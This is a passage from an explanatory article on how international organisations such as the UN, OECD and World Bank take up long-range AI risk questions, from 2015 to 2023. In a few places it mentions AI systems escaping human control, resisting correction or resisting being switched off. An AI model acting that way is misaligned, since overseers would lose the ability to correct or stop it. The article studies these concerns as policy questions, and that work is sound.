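# How long-range AI risk questions reach the agendas of international organisations

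## How international organisations set their agendas

International organisations such as the United Nations (UN), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) advise governments, study problems for them and bring them together to negotiate. Most of their current work on artificial intelligence (AI) concerns practical effects that members want to understand, such as those of AI tools on employment, public services or economic growth. Since about 2015, some researchers, advisers and campaigners have pressed these organisations to also consider how capable AI systems may become and whether people will keep control of them.

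Some of these people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human performance at most cognitive tasks. The outcome they fear most is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. For an international organisation to take up such a concern, somebody with the authority to do so has to give it time, staff or money; officials' interest is not enough. Here, an organisation's agenda means the subjects that formally receive these resources. It is usually much shorter than the list of subjects its leaders mention in speeches.

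### Long-range questions and impact assessments

Long-range AI questions concern how AI capabilities will develop over years or decades and the possible consequences, including severe and irreversible harm. One example is whether AI systems that do AI research could improve faster than governments can respond. An impact assessment examines how existing or imminent AI systems affect jobs, services, rights or growth, and there is a policymaker who wants the results. For instance, a labour ministry wants to know how many clerical jobs in its country chatbots could affect, and will use the answer in its next training budget.

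The same technology can prompt both kinds of question. They differ mainly in who is waiting for the answer and what evidence the analyst has. An analyst working for the labour ministry can use payroll records, household surveys and pilot projects. Because the outcome of the long-range question lies in the future, the analyst has to rely on trends, experiments on today's systems and arguments about where these lead. Policymakers need evidence before acting, but by the time it exists it may be too late to act, a problem known as the evidence dilemma. Organisations often respond with a foresight study, a structured account of several possible futures that officials use to test policies rather than to make predictions.

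Institutional demand is what member states, client governments, boards and donors ask an organisation to study or do. Advocacy is work meant to get the organisation to take up a question or position it has not asked about. An advocate of a long-range question therefore needs a good argument and also needs to find a person or government whose request counts as demand.

### Four degrees of uptake

Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts a policy idea as successful when a government chooses it over competing ideas and formally adopts it. That standard is too coarse for questions on which most international organisations will never legislate. A scale of four degrees, from lowest to highest, shows better how far a question has got.

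The lowest level is a mention, in which a leader or a meeting raises a matter but nobody has to act on it afterwards. For example, the United Nations announced that a President of the Security Council had scheduled an open high-level debate on maritime security for 20 May. A debate alone does not oblige any official to produce anything afterwards.

Next, someone with authority assigns staff to study the question and report on it. For the United Nations' *Mandate implementation review* (2025), the Secretary-General's staff examined how governments create, fund and review their instructions to the UN. Since 1946, these instructions have filled more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and presidential statements.

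A standing body has its own staff and money, and it returns to its subject each year whether or not interest in it is high. One example is the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries. Devex's *Does the World Bank have too many trust funds?* lists it among the biggest and best-known funds the Bank administers.

The highest degree is a decision, which commits governments or the organisation itself to a course of action on the substance. On 31 March 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted common principles for creating, carrying out and reviewing its instructions to the UN system. The vote was 168 to 4 with no abstentions, according to Global Issues' *UN80* (2026). The UN General Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026) also extended a working group on the subject, but only until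 30 April 2027, so the group is not a standing body. A resolution that only creates an expert panel is legally a decision, but on this scale it counts as a standing body, because governments have decided who will examine the problem without deciding what to do about it.

A question can move up the agenda quickly. The Secretary-General announced the UN80 reform programme in a letter of 11 March 2025 and published its study in August, and the General Assembly made its decision a little over a year after the letter. In this case the head of the organisation was the advocate and the problem was the organisation's own paperwork, conditions that few subjects enjoy. A higher place on the agenda does not guarantee influence either. The UN Secretariat published more than 1,100 reports in 2024, and nearly 65 per cent of them were downloaded fewer than 2,000 times. The United Nations rightly cautions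 that downloads do not prove a report's usefulness, but a commissioned study can clearly receive little attention.

### Who decides what the UN studies

At the UN, a mandate is the formal decision that authorises a body to work on a matter and limits what it may say. The Secretary-General's staff use the term for a request or directive in the UN Charter, or in a resolution or decision of a UN intergovernmental organ. More than 20 such organs issue mandates, and the main ones are the General Assembly, the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council. Under the 2026 resolution, decisions on mandates are "the exclusive prerogative of Member States", though secretariats and outside stakeholders may support governments in the process. A scientist or a charity with a long-range question therefore needs at least one government to propose it, and then enough others to vote for it or let it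 pass.

Under the new rules, a government proposing a mandate must now supply a concept note with the rationale, the objectives and expected impact, existing mandates in the area, the proposed activities, a rough cost, a lead UN entity and a timetable. These details are routine for a study of school meals, but the expected impact of a study of AI systems that do not exist yet is hard to describe, and the choice of lead entity can cause disputes among agencies. The UN General Assembly has also committed itself to commissioning only those reports that a resolution's objectives require. However, the resolution that sets out the new rules also directs governments to take the needs and interests of future generations into account, and the proponent of a long-range study can cite this provision.

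Winning a vote for a new mandate does not guarantee the money to carry it out. In 2024 more than 15 per cent of General Assembly resolutions called for new activities "within existing resources", that is, without extra funds. About 80 per cent of the UN system's income in 2023 came from voluntary contributions, and donors had earmarked over 85 per cent of that for particular purposes. A government that cannot win a vote may therefore still get work done by paying for it under an existing mandate.

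The Secretary-General can also start initiatives himself. UN80 is the clearest recent case. The United Nations' *UN80 Initiative* separates the measures he can take on his own authority from those that need action by member states. The General Assembly endorsed the general direction some months after the launch. This route is fast and suits a question that no government wants to lead on. It is weaker when the work needs a regular budget or must continue beyond one Secretary-General's term, because both depend on the governments he bypassed at the start.

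Questions can reach the Security Council more easily. Its fifteen members take turns as president for a month each, and the president arranges "signature events" on subjects of its choosing. Security Council Report's *Security Council Working Methods* records that Sierra Leone chose to organise two during its presidency in November 2025. One sympathetic government can therefore put a question before the Council during its month as president, though the question usually gets only a mention.

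### Committees and consensus at the OECD

The OECD is a group of mostly wealthy countries that compares policies and sets standards. Its governing Council consists of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission, and it decides by consensus. Below the Council, the OECD counts more than 300 committees, expert groups and working groups, in which national officials discuss drafts and ask for new work. A question normally reaches the OECD's agenda through one of these committees, because a delegate raises it or because the secretariat suggests it and no delegate objects.

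A question about AI then needs a place in the programme of work and budget, which the Council settles every two years on the Secretary-General's recommendations, as the OECD's *Secretary-General's Report to Ministers 2019* (2019) explains. The Council works by consensus, so one member's veto removes an item from the agenda, according to an older report for the US Congress, the Congressional Research Service's *The Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development*. A question therefore faces a harder test if it embarrasses one large member than if thirty members find it uninteresting.

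According to the OECD, countries may use voluntary contributions to support outputs in its programme of work. In 2019, these contributions came to about half of the €386 million regular budget. A minister who wants a foresight study can offer to pay for it, which makes it easier for the other members to agree, though the topic still has to fit the programme.

OECD documents vary widely in how official they are. A Recommendation of the Council carries the political commitment of the members that adopt it. A committee report is published with the committee's approval, after delegates have had a chance to object to individual sentences. A working paper appears under its authors' names, with a notice that it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members. Staff can therefore be bolder in working papers, which is where speculative material tends to appear. Newspapers and campaigners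 then attribute the warnings in these papers to the OECD, although no government represented there has taken a position on them.

### Clients, donors and flagship reports at the World Bank

The World Bank lends to developing countries and advises them. Its member governments are its shareholders, and their votes depend largely on their capital. They approve strategy, budgets and loans through a board of executive directors, but seldom choose individual studies. Most studies are part of what the World Bank's *Advice and Analytics* calls advisory services and analytics, non-lending work that helps an external client or audience advance a development objective. This work includes reports, policy notes, hands-on advice and training workshops.

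For country studies, the client is usually a government, and its plans determine what is studied. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2022* (2022), the Bank delivered 126 items of analysis and advice in the Philippines, including sector diagnostics in line with the government's programme. Its proposed work for Guyana included economic monitoring on demand. Governments also choose which sectors to prioritise for lending. The Center for Global Development, writing about health finance, lists this as a drawback because health has to compete with every other sector. A long-range AI question competes with roads and electricity, and few finance ministers will give it high priority.

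Donors have more room to shape the World Bank's work through its trust funds. The Bank administers some 360 of these funds, which governments and other partners pay into for agreed purposes. They finance close to two-thirds of the Bank's advisory and analytical products, according to its guide for donors (World Bank, 2024). One use listed in the World Bank's *Trust Funds and Partnerships* is support for "innovative or emerging policy areas" that the Bank and its partners regard as a priority. However, according to the World Bank's *2020 Trust Fund Annual Report*, the Bank and the donors agree on a fund's objectives before the fund exists, and the Bank must then spend the money on the purposes in the legal agreement. A donor that wants work on severe AI risk therefore has to get it into that agreement, because a fund for "digital skills", for example, could not be used for it later.

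Staff have the most discretion in the flagship reports. The best known is the *World Development Report*, which the Bank has published since 1978. No single client commissions it. A team under the chief economist writes it, and it carries a notice that the findings do not necessarily reflect the views of the executive directors or the governments they represent. An economist can use the report to ask what a technology may do to poor countries in twenty years without first finding a ministry interested in the question. The subject still has to be development, and the intended readers are governments that borrow from the Bank.

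### Policy windows, expert networks and gatekeepers

Procedural rules set out who can add a question to the agenda, but they do not explain why governments and officials add one question and leave another off for years. Political scientists have offered several explanations, which lead to different expectations about an uncertain risk that nobody has yet seen.

John Kingdon set out the most influential account of agenda setting in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise his purpose as explaining how policy is made when people can think of the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon described three largely separate streams of activity: the definition of problems, the development of policies by specialists, and politics. Occasionally the streams meet in a policy window, a short period in which a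 recognised problem, an available proposal and political will coincide. A policy entrepreneur is a person or group that works to attach a proposal to a problem during a policy window. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention often shifts suddenly to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, so the solution has to exist beforehand, and that most windows close before anyone can use them.

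An unseen risk is weak in Kingdon's problem stream because it has no victims and no indicator that worsens each quarter. His account suggests that such a risk will be neglected for a long time, then attract sudden interest after an accident, and that the accident will largely determine which version of the problem people discuss. If AI systems were involved in a serious cyberattack, the policy window would open widest for cybersecurity proposals. A proposal about loss of control would have a chance only if someone had already written it in language diplomats could adopt, and could show how it related to the attack. The theory may fit the UN or the OECD less well, because Kingdon wrote about one government, whereas political will in an international organisation requires many governments with different election calendars to be willing at once.

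Peter Haas gave experts a larger part. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge within it. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act;
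- beliefs about what causes the problems in their field;
- standards for judging what counts as valid knowledge;
- a common policy enterprise, meaning practices directed at a set of problems in the conviction that human welfare will benefit.

Leaders who do not understand a technical problem cannot tell where their country's interest lies, so they ask specialists, who frame the issue and propose policies. If the specialists gain positions in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the original scare. Haas's example of an uncertain and invisible danger is the thinning of the ozone layer, which scientists only hypothesised at first.

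This account is more hopeful for long-range AI questions, because uncertainty creates demand for advice. But Haas attached conditions, two of which are hard to meet. He observed that when evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the matter more than technical merit does. Researchers who disagree about whether loss of control is plausible, or about what would count as evidence for it, do not yet share the beliefs and standards in his definition. He also held that leaders often turn to experts only after a crisis or shock breaks institutional habit, although a scientific finding that reaches the news can itself be the shock.

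He also wrote in his essay that leaders look to such communities for descriptions of processes and of the likely consequences of action, not for guesses about the probability of discrete events. On this view, an estimate that AGI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving by some date would be less useful to an official than an account of how people might lose control of a system and which measure would prevent it.

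The evidence for the theory of epistemic communities is narrower than its reputation suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the theory had developed little since the original volume and that most researchers had studied only groups of scientists and single cases. Haas himself conceded that the international distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow their experts.

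In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Charli Carpenter (2011) examined why campaigners had secured bans on particular weapons since the early 1990s while at least as many comparable weapons had drawn no campaign. She compared landmines and blinding lasers, against which norms existed, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, for which norms were not then being seriously considered. She argued that an important part of the explanation was how the best-connected organisations in the advocacy network chose their issues, and that states and the activists who first raised an issue mattered less than her colleagues had assumed. A gatekeeper, in the sense drawn from her work, is an official or organisation whose acceptance or refusal largely decides whether others take up an issue.

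The later history of autonomous weapons fits her argument well. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control had raised the issue since 2004, but other campaigners virtually ignored it, according to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. In 2012 Human Rights Watch, a large and well-connected organisation, published on the subject, and by April 2013 a coalition was launching a campaign outside Parliament in London. After eight years of warnings, the campaign took only a few months to organise, but the technology had also advanced in the meantime, so the case does not isolate the gatekeeper's effect.

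Carpenter's argument implies that the severity of an unseen risk is a poor guide to how much attention it will receive. A central organisation has limited staff and a reputation to protect, so it may turn down a speculative issue that would be grave if true. Others then take the refusal as a judgement on the issue's merits. A question may also advance a long way without a disaster or scientific consensus if the right organisation accepts it.

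The accounts differ most clearly over what would happen if a serious AI incident occurred while specialists still disagreed about loss of control. If Kingdon is right, a prepared advocate would have a real chance of getting the question onto the agenda in the following weeks. If Haas is right, governments would probably interpret the incident according to interests they already had. Someone who follows Carpenter would first find out which well-connected organisation had decided to speak about the issue, before considering the incident or the specialists' views.

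### A constructed example: office work in 2030

This example and the documents in it are invented. An adviser asks, "What if AI agents can do most remote office work by 2030?" An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision. The adviser worries about jobs, and also that firms and ministries would hand so much work to agents that nobody could reliably check, stop or replace them.

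At the World Bank, the adviser needs a client and finds one in the finance ministry of a lower-middle-income country that earns much of its foreign currency from call centres and bookkeeping for companies abroad. The question becomes how exposed the country's service exports and clerical jobs are to automation, and what the government should do before 2030. Economists can answer this with employment data, export figures and a few assumptions about adoption. They will advise on training, electricity, internet access and income support, for which the Bank can also lend. The ministry does not build advanced AI and cannot influence those who do, so it would consider a chapter on whether humanity can control such systems outside its responsibility.

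An OECD committee agrees to a scenario paper, and the question becomes "How might labour markets and public administration differ in 2030 under slow, steady and very fast progress in AI?" Almost all of the adviser's "what if" remains, because scenarios are meant to explore hypotheticals. Loss of control has a fair chance of appearing in the fastest scenario. But delegates will read the draft, and they are likely to prefer "challenges for human oversight" to a description of systems that officials cannot switch off. They may also ask for all scenarios to be treated as equally possible, which would remove the adviser's claim that the fastest one deserves urgent attention.

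For a UN scientific brief, the question becomes "What is the evidence that AI agents can perform remote office tasks, how fast is performance improving, and where do experts disagree?" The writers can discuss control directly if there are experiments on whether systems follow instructions or resist correction. They will be reluctant to assume a capability that nobody has demonstrated, and they will probably replace the year 2030 with a range of expert opinion.

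| Part of the question | World Bank country study | OECD scenario paper | UN scientific brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supposition ("what if") | Becomes a high case beside the baseline | Stays, as one future among several | Gives way to a review of evidence |
| What AI agents can do | An assumption from outside sources | Varies between scenarios | The main subject |
| "Most remote office work" | Shrinks to the country's exposed occupations | Stays, for member economies generally | Breaks up into tasks with measurements |
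| "By 2030" | Stays, as a planning date | Stays, as a common horizon | Becomes a range of expert views |
| Jobs and incomes | Nearly the whole study | A large part | A short section |
| Loss of control | Usually falls out | May survive in one scenario, in milder words | Survives where there is evidence to cite |

Jobs stay in every draft because each organisation has members who will ask about them and officials who know how to count them. Loss of control over AI has no such backers. The evidence for it is indirect, the measures against it are up to a few companies and the states that host them, and those states may sit on the committee that approves the text.

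A skilled adviser can sometimes preserve part of a long-range AI risk question by turning it into an operational one. A country's finance ministry may well want to know whether its tax office could keep working if it had to switch off its AI agents for a month. That question would fit a country study, and the answer could be useful in a real emergency. But the study would then deal with supplier dependence and backup procedures, and would leave out the possibility that the agents themselves resist being switched off.

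## First attempts, 2015 to 2022

Researchers spoke to UN delegates about long-range AI questions in October 2015, when few diplomats dealt with AI. The speakers were Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with technological risks. Both had argued that AI could surpass human abilities and that people might then be unable to control it.

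### A briefing in New York

They spoke at a side event, a meeting that a delegation or agency holds alongside an official session and that adopts nothing. Georgia's mission to the UN and the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) held it at UN headquarters on 7 October. According to UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), 130 people from more than 65 countries attended. Most presumably came for the main subject, how countries can prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers. Georgia had been the first country to adopt a national CBRN plan with UNICRI's help, and wanted others to follow.

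The Future of Humanity Institute recorded that Bostrom and Tegmark led a briefing on the current and likely future capabilities of AI and autonomous robots. The briefing came late in the programme. In the video Tegmark posted a week later in *AI safety at the United Nations* (2015), his talk starts almost two hours in and Bostrom's starts twenty minutes after that.

The participants described the briefing differently afterwards. Tegmark said it was about how to avoid AI risk. The Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) presented it as a talk on national and international security. UNICRI stressed misuse, particularly the risk that terrorists might use autonomous systems to deliver CBRN materials, which was an obvious focus for a crime institute at a meeting on weapons materials. Its account refers to "potential future" AI but does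 not mention that people might lose control of such systems.

Georgia continued to raise the subject for a while. Its ambassador, Kaha Imnadze, chaired an informal group of states interested in CBRN security. UNICRI (2016) quoted a statement he made that December about raising international awareness of what AI could do now and in future. At a second event, in October 2016, the outside speaker came from 1QBit, a quantum computing company. On the scale of uptake, this counts as a mention, repeated once or twice by a friendly government.

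### UNICRI's centre in The Hague

UNICRI dates its programme on AI and robotics to early 2015, months before the two researchers spoke, so they did not prompt its interest in AI. They were well known and could explain the subject to delegates.

On 29 September 2016, UNICRI's director, Cindy Smith, announced that the institute was opening a centre on AI and robotics, the first in the UN system. UNICRI said the centre aimed to improve policymakers' understanding of both risks and benefits and get them to start discussing solutions. Its plans included a risk assessment, training and expert meetings, and the Dutch government and the city of The Hague supported it. Smith signed the agreement with the Netherlands on 7 September 2017 (UNICRI, 2017), and UNICRI held a launch ceremony in July 2019 (UNICRI, 2019). The centre dates its opening to the signing. By that measure, UNICRI, which had an existing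 mandate and a willing host, created a standing body less than three years after starting its programme.

An aim this broad could have covered long-range questions, but the centre's best-known work concerns the police. *The United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI)*, a profile by the cyber expertise network GFCE, describes the institute's special focus as crime, justice and other threats to security. The projects it lists include a toolkit for responsible use of AI in law enforcement, which the centre produced with INTERPOL, using European Union funding.

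Bostrom and Tegmark's long-range question did not become a permanent part of the centre's work, although nobody had to reject it. UNICRI's mandate is crime and justice, police forces wanted guidance, and a donor was prepared to pay for it. UNICRI complained that even best practice for AI in policing was still a fringe issue, "confined to the realms of science fiction". An institute that had to defend police software against this charge had little reason to add superintelligence to its programme. The centre was still operating in 2026, according to UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, so it has outlasted most initiatives of the period. Judged by institutional form alone, it would count as the greatest success of these years.

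### AI for Good

A larger attempt to give AI a place at the UN began in Geneva. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for information and communication technologies, held the first AI for Good Global Summit on 7–9 June 2017 with the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions for inventors. About 500 people took part. The organisers wanted to know how AI could help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals, which governments adopted in 2015 as targets for 2030 on poverty, health, education and other matters.

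ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017) records discussion of long-range questions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compared people who build intelligent machines with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He argued that machines would be very good at carrying out their instructions and that people have a long history of specifying the wrong purpose. Participants in a group on ethics discussed monitoring what AI systems do and deciding in advance at what level of risk to use a "kill switch". Robert Kirkpatrick of UN Global Pulse, the UN's data laboratory, thought existing instruments did not address the risks of "generalized AI" and could imagine an international convention.

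Other experts in the room gave delegates reasons to wait. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who later became a prominent voice on AI risk, said researchers were "very, very far" from human-level AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thought machines could do only tasks that take a person about a second of thought. An official who heard Russell and Bengio on the same day could reasonably have concluded that the problem was real but could be left to a later decade.

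The participants split into sixteen working groups, none of which was devoted to the control of advanced AI. Their subjects included hunger, smart cities, disaster relief and the future of work. ITU cited Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's who studied threats to human survival, but on how software that reads text aloud could help people who cannot read.

Applications had been the summits' purpose from the start, so the summits did not abandon long-range questions for them. The emphasis did narrow in the second year. For the May 2018 summit, teams were to propose strategies that others could carry out in the near term, on subjects such as mapping poverty from satellite images, and mentors would judge the proposals partly by feasibility and scalability, according to ITU's *2nd ‘AI for Good Global Summit’ takes action* (2018). The organisers still promised "trusted, safe and inclusive"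 AI, but a proposal for research on systems that did not yet exist would have scored badly.

This choice suited XPRIZE, which looks for solutions that a team can build. It also suited the many UN members that are developing countries, for whom a crop-disease detector was more attractive than a debate about AI being developed in California. ITU also needed a subject on which its members accepted its authority, and they did not accept it on AI in general.

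That became plain at its plenipotentiary conference in Dubai in late 2018, where member states set ITU's priorities for the next four years. A proposed resolution on AI failed. Buckridge, writing for the internet registry RIPE NCC, called it the most notable victim of disputes over ITU's mandate. Some of the opposition came from civil society. Global Partners Digital's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2018* (2024) lists AI among the sensitive subjects that campaigners wanted to keep out of a closed forum of governments and leave to more open ones. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reported concern that ITU was entering fields where it lacked expertise, and noted that most delegates came from telecommunications ministries. The same conference readily affirmed ITU's role in the development goals (ITU, 2018).

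The Dubai dispute shows what ITU would have risked by presenting itself as the UN's authority on where AI was heading, although it came after the first two summits and so cannot have caused their focus. Members adopted their first AI resolution only in 2022, in Bucharest. Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* notes that the resolution confined the agency to AI related to telecommunications and "within its mandate and core competencies". The business association USCIB had supported this limit because it feared that broader work might stifle innovation. The summits were non-binding, but they helped to justify this mandate, which covered only applications in a single industry. One proposal for the resolution, in a conference document from ITU (2022), listed both AI for Good and UNICRI among the precedents.

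### Counting existential risk in UN documents

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, examined how much attention the UN paid to existential risks, dangers that could kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They searched the UN Digital Library, the organisation's online collection of documents, and sorted the mentions they found by danger. Of 97 mentions, 67 (69 per cent) were about nuclear war. The other 30 were about other dangers or existential risk in general.

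They considered this inadequate and urged member states to press for action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanic eruptions, following the model of the UN's existing efforts on nuclear war and on asteroids and comets that pass near the Earth. They were realistic about procedure in addressing governments rather than the secretariat.

In a collection as large as the UN's, 97 is a tiny number, and most of the mentions still concerned nuclear weapons three decades after the Cold War. These figures support only a modest conclusion, because a count of mentions gives a passing phrase in a speech the same weight as a paragraph in a resolution. The count also doesn't measure staff or money, and a treaty body may spend years on a danger that its documents never call existential. AI's percentage is its share of all the mentions, so more mentions of nuclear war would lower it even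 if officials spent as much time on AI as before.

Officials may also avoid the vocabulary on purpose. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people in late 2019 and 2020 who worked on policy for AI or biotechnology, including officials of the UN, the European Commission, the British government and the US Congress. One who had tried to interest decision-makers in AGI said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, and suggested the phrase "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped that in a few years he could mention the subject to a general without looking like "a doomsday prepper". Boyd and Wilson's low count may therefore reflect caution about wording as well as a lack of interest.

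The interviews also support the view that incentives matter more than ignorance. An intergovernmental official told Nathan and Hyams that bodies such as the World Bank and the World Health Organization had little reason to look at risk, because their staff respond to members' mandates, the news cycle and rival agencies. Another interviewee blamed a lack of time, comparing lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. These accounts suggest why an official could agree with Boyd and Wilson's article without acting on it. However, the sample was small and began with the researchers' trusted contacts, so it is weak evidence of how common these opinions were.

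### Future generations as a way in

By the end of 2020, a major UN publication had covered existential risk. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the *Human Development Report*, an editorially independent flagship study best known for ranking countries by health, education and income. The 2020 edition (UNDP, 2020) dealt with the Anthropocene, the idea that human activity now shapes the planet. It included a seven-page contribution by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and colleague of Bostrom's. *Existential risks to humanity* (Ord, 2020) presented the subject to development specialists.

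In *The Precipice*, a book published earlier that year, Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at about one in ten, higher than for any other danger he considered. His purpose at UNDP was broader. He told the Future of Humanity Institute that he wanted to connect existential risk with human development, and that the UN already did much on individual risks but less on existential risk as a whole. Treating AI as one of several existential risks made the argument easier to fit into a report about the environment and inequality, and readers could accept it without forming a view on AI. UNDP invited him back for the next edition, and *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (Ord 2022), his contribution to it, discusses how to design such institutions. A signed contribution does not commit UNDP or governments to its author's conclusions,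 but it lets later officials cite a UN publication rather than only a philosopher's book.

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, went further in *Our Common Agenda*, published in September 2021. A year earlier, in their declaration on the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary, governments had asked him for recommendations on current and future challenges. The request was very general, so his staff had considerable freedom to decide what to include. He proposed a special envoy for future generations, a regular report on strategic foresight and global risk, and a summit on the future. He also called for better definitions of extreme, catastrophic and existential risks.

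His proposals on AI were more conventional. He proposed a global digital compact that would, among other things, promote regulation of AI in line with shared values, and he wanted internationally agreed limits on autonomous weapons. The report covered existential risk and AI separately. Its proposals on catastrophe concerned how the UN should prepare for shocks of any kind, while those on AI were part of a list of digital problems that included internet access, data protection and misleading content. It did not treat loss of control as a separate subject. Governments that supported the report had agreed to think further ahead, but they could do so without discussing AGI.

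The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance began work in Geneva the same year. Its founders, Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer, named it after Herbert Simon, an economist who studied how people decide with limited time and information. They wanted to help diplomats and international civil servants give more weight to future generations and catastrophic risks. Geneva was a sensible base because it hosts many UN agencies and disarmament talks, and a small organisation there can get to know the officials who draft texts.

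The institute offered agencies help with work they already had a mandate to do, rather than running a public campaign. In 2023, slightly after this period, for example, it worked with the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), the International Science Council (ISC) and a Cambridge research centre on a briefing note about hazards that could be catastrophic or existential. UNDRR and ISC had designed the note to build on their earlier definitions of hazards, and afterwards commissioned a further review. The exercise was familiar to an agency that classifies floods and epidemics, although some of the hazards were unusual. This approach gives the institute access but less independence, because the partner agency decides which questions fit its mandate.

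### Why autonomous weapons moved faster

Opponents of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, got a hearing from governments much sooner. Their campaign began in April 2013, and that November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, agreed to discuss the subject. They held the first, informal talks in Geneva in May 2014. A formal group of governmental experts, which the parties created in 2016, first met in November 2017.

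On 9 October 2015, two days after Bostrom and Tegmark's briefing in New York, the UN's disarmament research institute held an event there on cyber and autonomous weapons (UNODA, *Side Event on Cyber and Autonomous Weapons*, 2015). Both were side events, but the institute's accompanied the General Assembly's disarmament committee, and its audience could take the subject back to an existing treaty process.

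One common explanation is that a weapon has a visible victim. People can easily picture a machine mistaking a civilian for a soldier, and news of drone strikes had made that picture familiar. In 2013 the campaigners could not point to a confirmed victim of a fully autonomous weapon, but it was enough that people could imagine one. Loss of control over advanced AI is harder to imagine, because everyone is a possible victim and the sequence of events is disputed.

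The existing treaty probably mattered more. Its parties can add protocols on new weapons, and in 1995 they used one to ban blinding lasers before armies had deployed them widely. Diplomats therefore had a forum, a procedure and a precedent for acting early. Some governments were also willing to use them. Pakistan called for a ban in 2013, and France chaired the first talks. Georgia and the Netherlands had helped UNICRI, but neither asked other states to negotiate about advanced AI.

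It is also unclear what such a negotiation would have been about. The weapons campaigners wanted a ban, but the researchers had, in Kingdon's terms, a problem and no proposal that a delegate could put forward. The Future of Humanity Institute's (2017) main recommendations to governments on existential risk concerned research on climate engineering, planning for engineered pandemics, and international support for reducing existential risk in general, and none was specific to AI.

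Carpenter's account tests this explanation. The treaty existed and people could imagine the victims throughout the eight years of warnings before Human Rights Watch took up the issue, yet the treaty's parties did nothing. Carpenter also counted depleted uranium among the neglected weapons, although the same treaty was available and veterans and people living near battlefields blamed it for illnesses. Even allowing for advances in the technology, acceptance by a well-connected organisation explains the timing better than victims or treaties do.

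Her account is less convincing about what happened next. UNICRI and ITU both accepted AI as a subject, and ITU could bring twenty UN agencies to a summit, but neither took up the long-range question. A gatekeeper adopts the version of an issue that it knows how to work on. Human Rights Watch documents harm to civilians and argues from the laws of war, which suited a campaign about weapons. No organisation of similar standing had a comparable way of working on AI systems that might escape human control. The gatekeeper seems to explain when the issue of autonomous weapons began to advance, and the treaty and sponsoring states explain why it then advanced so fast.

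Progress then slowed. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any state developing autonomous weapons could block an agreement. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, but by the end of 2022 they had still not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

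## The UN takes up AI risk, 2023 to 2024

In 2015 Bostrom and Tegmark spoke late in the programme of a side event on chemical and biological dangers. By November 2023 a scientist had warned the Security Council of human extinction, some 30 governments had adopted a declaration that mentioned control of AI, and the UN Secretary-General had appointed a group to advise him on governing AI. All three happened within about four months, and no AI disaster preceded them.

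The new element was ChatGPT, a chatbot that the US company OpenAI released in November 2022. It reached 100 million users in two months, and officials who had never dealt with AI could try it at their desks. Soon afterwards, some of the people who built such systems began to warn about them in public.

### The extinction statement and Guterres's response

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed. They included the chief executives of leading AI developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as two winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. One of the prizewinners,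 Yoshua Bengio, had told the Geneva summit in 2017 that human-level AI was very far off.

The sentence left out how AI might cause extinction, how soon, and what governments should do about it, which made it easy to sign and easy for officials to repeat. In a YouGov poll that July, 70 per cent of 1,001 US voters agreed with it, but in 2024 only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did.

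António Guterres responded on 12 June at a press briefing about disinformation and hate speech on digital platforms. He said the alarm bells over generative AI were deafening, and loudest from its developers. "We must take those warnings seriously," he added (*Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, 2023).

Guterres also told journalists that these experts had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". The signatories, who were researchers and executives, had asked for priority alongside nuclear war, which is a weaker claim because a government can prioritise a danger it considers much less likely. Within two weeks of their request, a newspaper report by Massoud (2023), *UN chief warns AI threat on par with nuclear war*, attributed the comparison to Guterres himself.

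Guterres was more careful than the headline suggests. Alaska Native News reported that, in the same remarks, he said generative AI must not distract people from the damage digital technology was already doing. This was the main objection to the warning he had taken up.

### The Security Council meets on AI

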